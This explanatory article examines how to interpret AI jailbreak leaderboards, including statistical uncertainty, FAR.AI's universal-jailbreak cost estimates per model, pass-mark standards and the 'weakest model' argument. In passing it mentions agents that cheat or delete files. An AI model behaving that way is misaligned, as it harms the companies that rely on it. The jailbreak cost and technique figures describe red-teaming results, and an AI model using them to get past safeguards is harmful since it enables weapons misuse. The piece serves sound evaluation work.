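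Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of attacks in each group and r is how strongly results within a group are correlated. If r is 0.1, a modest value invented for illustration, the design effect is about 5.2, and the 1,000 attacks provide only about as much information as 190 independent ones. The intervals widen to 3.6–10.7% for Grok, 0.7–4.9% for Gemini and 0–2.0% for the other two, so Gemini's interval now overlaps with all the others. Timm and colleagues correct their cost estimates for related attacks, but a Wilson interval includes no such correction.

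The expert's 500 hand-built attacks remove most of the doubt that Gemini is less secure than the top two, Claude and GPT. Of the 500, 231 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none were for Claude or GPT. Even if they counted as only 23 independent attacks, one per core strategy, the same rates would mean about 11 successes against Gemini and none against the other two. That gap would be very unlikely if the three models were equally secure.

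Chance affects scores more in smaller tests. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, so each request changes a score by two percentage points. Their fictional-story attack worked on 32% of requests against Vicuna (interval 21–46%) and 50% against Qwen3 (37–63%). Even this 18-point difference falls just short of the usual threshold in a standard significance test that treats the two sets of results as independent.

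A test needs far more attempts to detect a small gap between two scores than a large one. On Gray Swan's biological benchmark, a single jailbreak attempt succeeds 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol. A tester would need about 29,000 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. For the chemical benchmark's gap between Astra (1.4%) and Gemini 4 Neon (5.7%), about 290 attempts on each would be enough. Readers therefore have reason to treat Astra and Sol as tied on biology unless they know that the test was very large.

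### From one failure to "safer overall"

More attempts make a score more precise, but they don't make it evidence for a broader claim. The claim that a model failed a test needs the least support. One successful attack is enough, provided somebody has checked it and recorded which version of the model was attacked. *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, gives an example. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks.

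The weakness that people found by working on GPT-5.5 for six hours is good evidence that the version they tested could be broken. It is much weaker evidence about the version customers use now, because OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times and the institute could not verify how well the final safeguards worked. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The updates may have helped, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may have missed the weakness.

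To show that one model fails more often than another, evaluators need to test both with the same attacks and the same harmful requests, and use a judge whose errors are similar for both. The gap also has to be larger than sampling error. Timm and colleagues meet these conditions reasonably well when they write that, in the week of 13 July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest failure rates "for universal jailbreaks" among the models they compared. The quoted phrase limits the result to attackers who use fixed, reusable attacks like FAR.AI's.

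A claim about a whole domain, such as chemical weapons, needs harmful requests that represent the domain and some reason to think the answers would help an attacker. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that hundreds of jailbreaks worked on the two weakest models "across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats". This claim holds for the other domains but is wrong about biology for Grok 4.5, as is the post's $58 claim.

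It is less certain how useful those answers would be to an attacker. Earlier research found that jailbreaking a model can make its answers worse, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they cite newer research in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. They also argue that the differences between models are too large for the tax to change the comparison. This argument is convincing for the gap between the top two models and the others, since nearly all of Grok's and Gemini's jailbroken answers would have to be useless to close it. It is less convincing for the gap between Grok and Gemini, which a moderate difference in answer quality could offset.

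The Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by severity, which would reflect such differences. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities.

Showing that a model is safer overall requires tests of misuse, prompt injection and agent behaviour, preferably on the product people use. It also requires a defensible way to weigh the results, because safety benchmarks often conflict. Whitehead's headline about "wide safety gaps" between models is broader than the article's summary, which describes differences in how models behave as autonomous agents. A model could behave unsafely as an agent and still be hard to jailbreak.

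The weighting matters unless one model does better on everything, and even GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Neon reportedly doesn't extend to prompt injection.

Artificial Analysis offers its Safety Index as a way to choose "the most appropriate models" for particular uses, which is a more limited claim than saying which model is safest. A developer whose model ranks first can fairly say that it best balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, for the harms tested. Calling it the safest would require evidence about the many risks the index leaves out.

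### Ranks and pass marks

A rank compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. A model can rank first and still be easy to jailbreak, or rank last and still be well protected. A pass mark compares each model with a fixed requirement, so evaluators don't need to separate tied models.

FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. The standard lists common jailbreak techniques and requires that no known or easily found combination of them can reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fall short of the standard, and Grok's more frequent failures make no difference to that result.

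FAR.AI argues that failing the standard is more informative than passing it. The standard requires only protection against easily obtained attacks, using defences that other developers have described publicly and already use in their products, so a developer whose model fails can't say that nobody knows how to prevent the problem. We learn much less from a pass, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, many kinds of harm, and all failures that don't involve misuse.

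A model can also pass by luck. If one in every 1,000 random combinations were a universal jailbreak for it, a search of 1,000 would still find none about 37% of the time. The hand-built attacks make a lucky pass less likely, but no finite test can rule it out.

The main objection is that developers may aim for the pass mark itself. They could train a model to recognise FAR.AI's 67 techniques without making it better at resisting others. They could also block nearly every question about chemistry, since FAR.AI's test includes no harmless requests. And once a model has passed, its developer has less reason to improve it.

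Some of this would be welcome, because a developer that adds filters to meet the standard makes its product harder to misuse, whatever its motive. There are also more than 100 million possible combinations, too many to block one by one. FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks change, which should help as long as it keeps some new attacks secret until it has used them. Adding harmless requests would deal with the other shortcut.

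A pass mark may also need to rise as models become more capable, because the same jailbreak does more damage on a model that knows more. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to decide how safeguards should strengthen with capability, judge whether they work, or compare them across models. FAR.AI's standard offers an answer for common jailbreaks, but safeguards that barely pass today could be too weak for a successor model that knows much more about biology.

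### Why the weakest model matters

FAR.AI argues that the risk to the public depends more on the least safe model than on the safest, because an attacker who is refused by one model can try another company's. Most rankings draw attention to the safest model.

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for chemistry costs $102 for Grok 4.5, $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for each of the other two models. An attacker who can choose freely among the four and knows which is cheapest to break would pay $102, even if Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Claude. If xAI made Grok as expensive to break as Claude, the attacker's cost would rise to $307. Google would have to do the same for Gemini before it exceeded $14,200.

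Even then, open-weight models could keep the effort needed for an attack low. In his talk, Davies said they were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. He also found that general capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so an attacker may be able to find a model with weak safeguards without giving up much capability.

The argument has limits. Switching models takes time, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that an attacker may give up or attract attention before finding a vulnerable one. Many people also don't know which model is weakest, although they can find out from a public leaderboard. And models aren't interchangeable for the most difficult tasks. If only one or two can give serious help with a biological weapon, the safeguards on those models matter a great deal, however weak the other models'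 safeguards are.

The argument also applies only to misuse. If a company's agent reads customers' e-mail, its risk from prompt injection doesn't change when a competitor uses a stronger or weaker model. For prompt injection, and for agents that cheat or delete files, the rank that matters to a company is that of the model it has chosen.

### What to ask about a score

Chouldechova and colleagues end their paper with four recommendations for testers, and Nguyen and colleagues give a longer list of what testers should record. Readers can turn them into a few questions:

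- What counted as a success, and does the percentage refer to answers or to harmful goals?
- Would answering the test's requests really cause harm?
- Did every model face the same attacks, with the same number of attempts? How often did the plain requests succeed when testers repeated them as many times?
- How often was the judge wrong about each model? Did the same judge also guide the attack, which might then have learned to please the judge without getting useful answers?
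- Which version of the model did the testers use, and with what settings?
- Did they repeat the whole test? If not, Nguyen and colleagues advise treating the differences as a description of one run. Collecting 100 answers to each request doesn't count as 100 runs.

Testers need to keep the result of every attempt, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that many faulty comparisons can't be corrected from the published totals. FAR.AI answers most of these questions in its report, while xAI answers few of them in its card for Grok 4.5.

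A buyer can use a leaderboard to make a shortlist, treat models with overlapping intervals as tied, and choose among them on price or over-refusal. The next step is to test the product itself. If none of 300 independent harmful requests succeeds, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true rate for requests of that kind is below about 1%. Ranking the finalists takes more requests, about 770 per model to reliably tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. For most buyers, setting a maximum acceptable failure rate is therefore more practical than looking for the best model.

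Journalists can check whether a headline claims more than the test measured. "Researchers jailbreak two of four leading AI models" would have been an accurate headline for FAR.AI's results. Antipov's headline about a $58 nuclear bomb fails this check, and FAR.AI cautions that its dollar figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market". An accurate report would also give the date and exact model, and state when the leaders are tied.

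A pass mark is more useful to regulators than a ranking. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a pass mark in public contracts, refer to it in international agreements, and use the results to decide which models and domains to test further. A rule for public contracts would be the easiest to introduce, but it would cover only the models a government buys, and attackers could use any of the others. To make misuse harder overall, the requirement would have to apply to every sufficiently capable model on the market. For open-weight models, a regulator would also need to know before release how much the model could help an attacker with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them after the model has passed.
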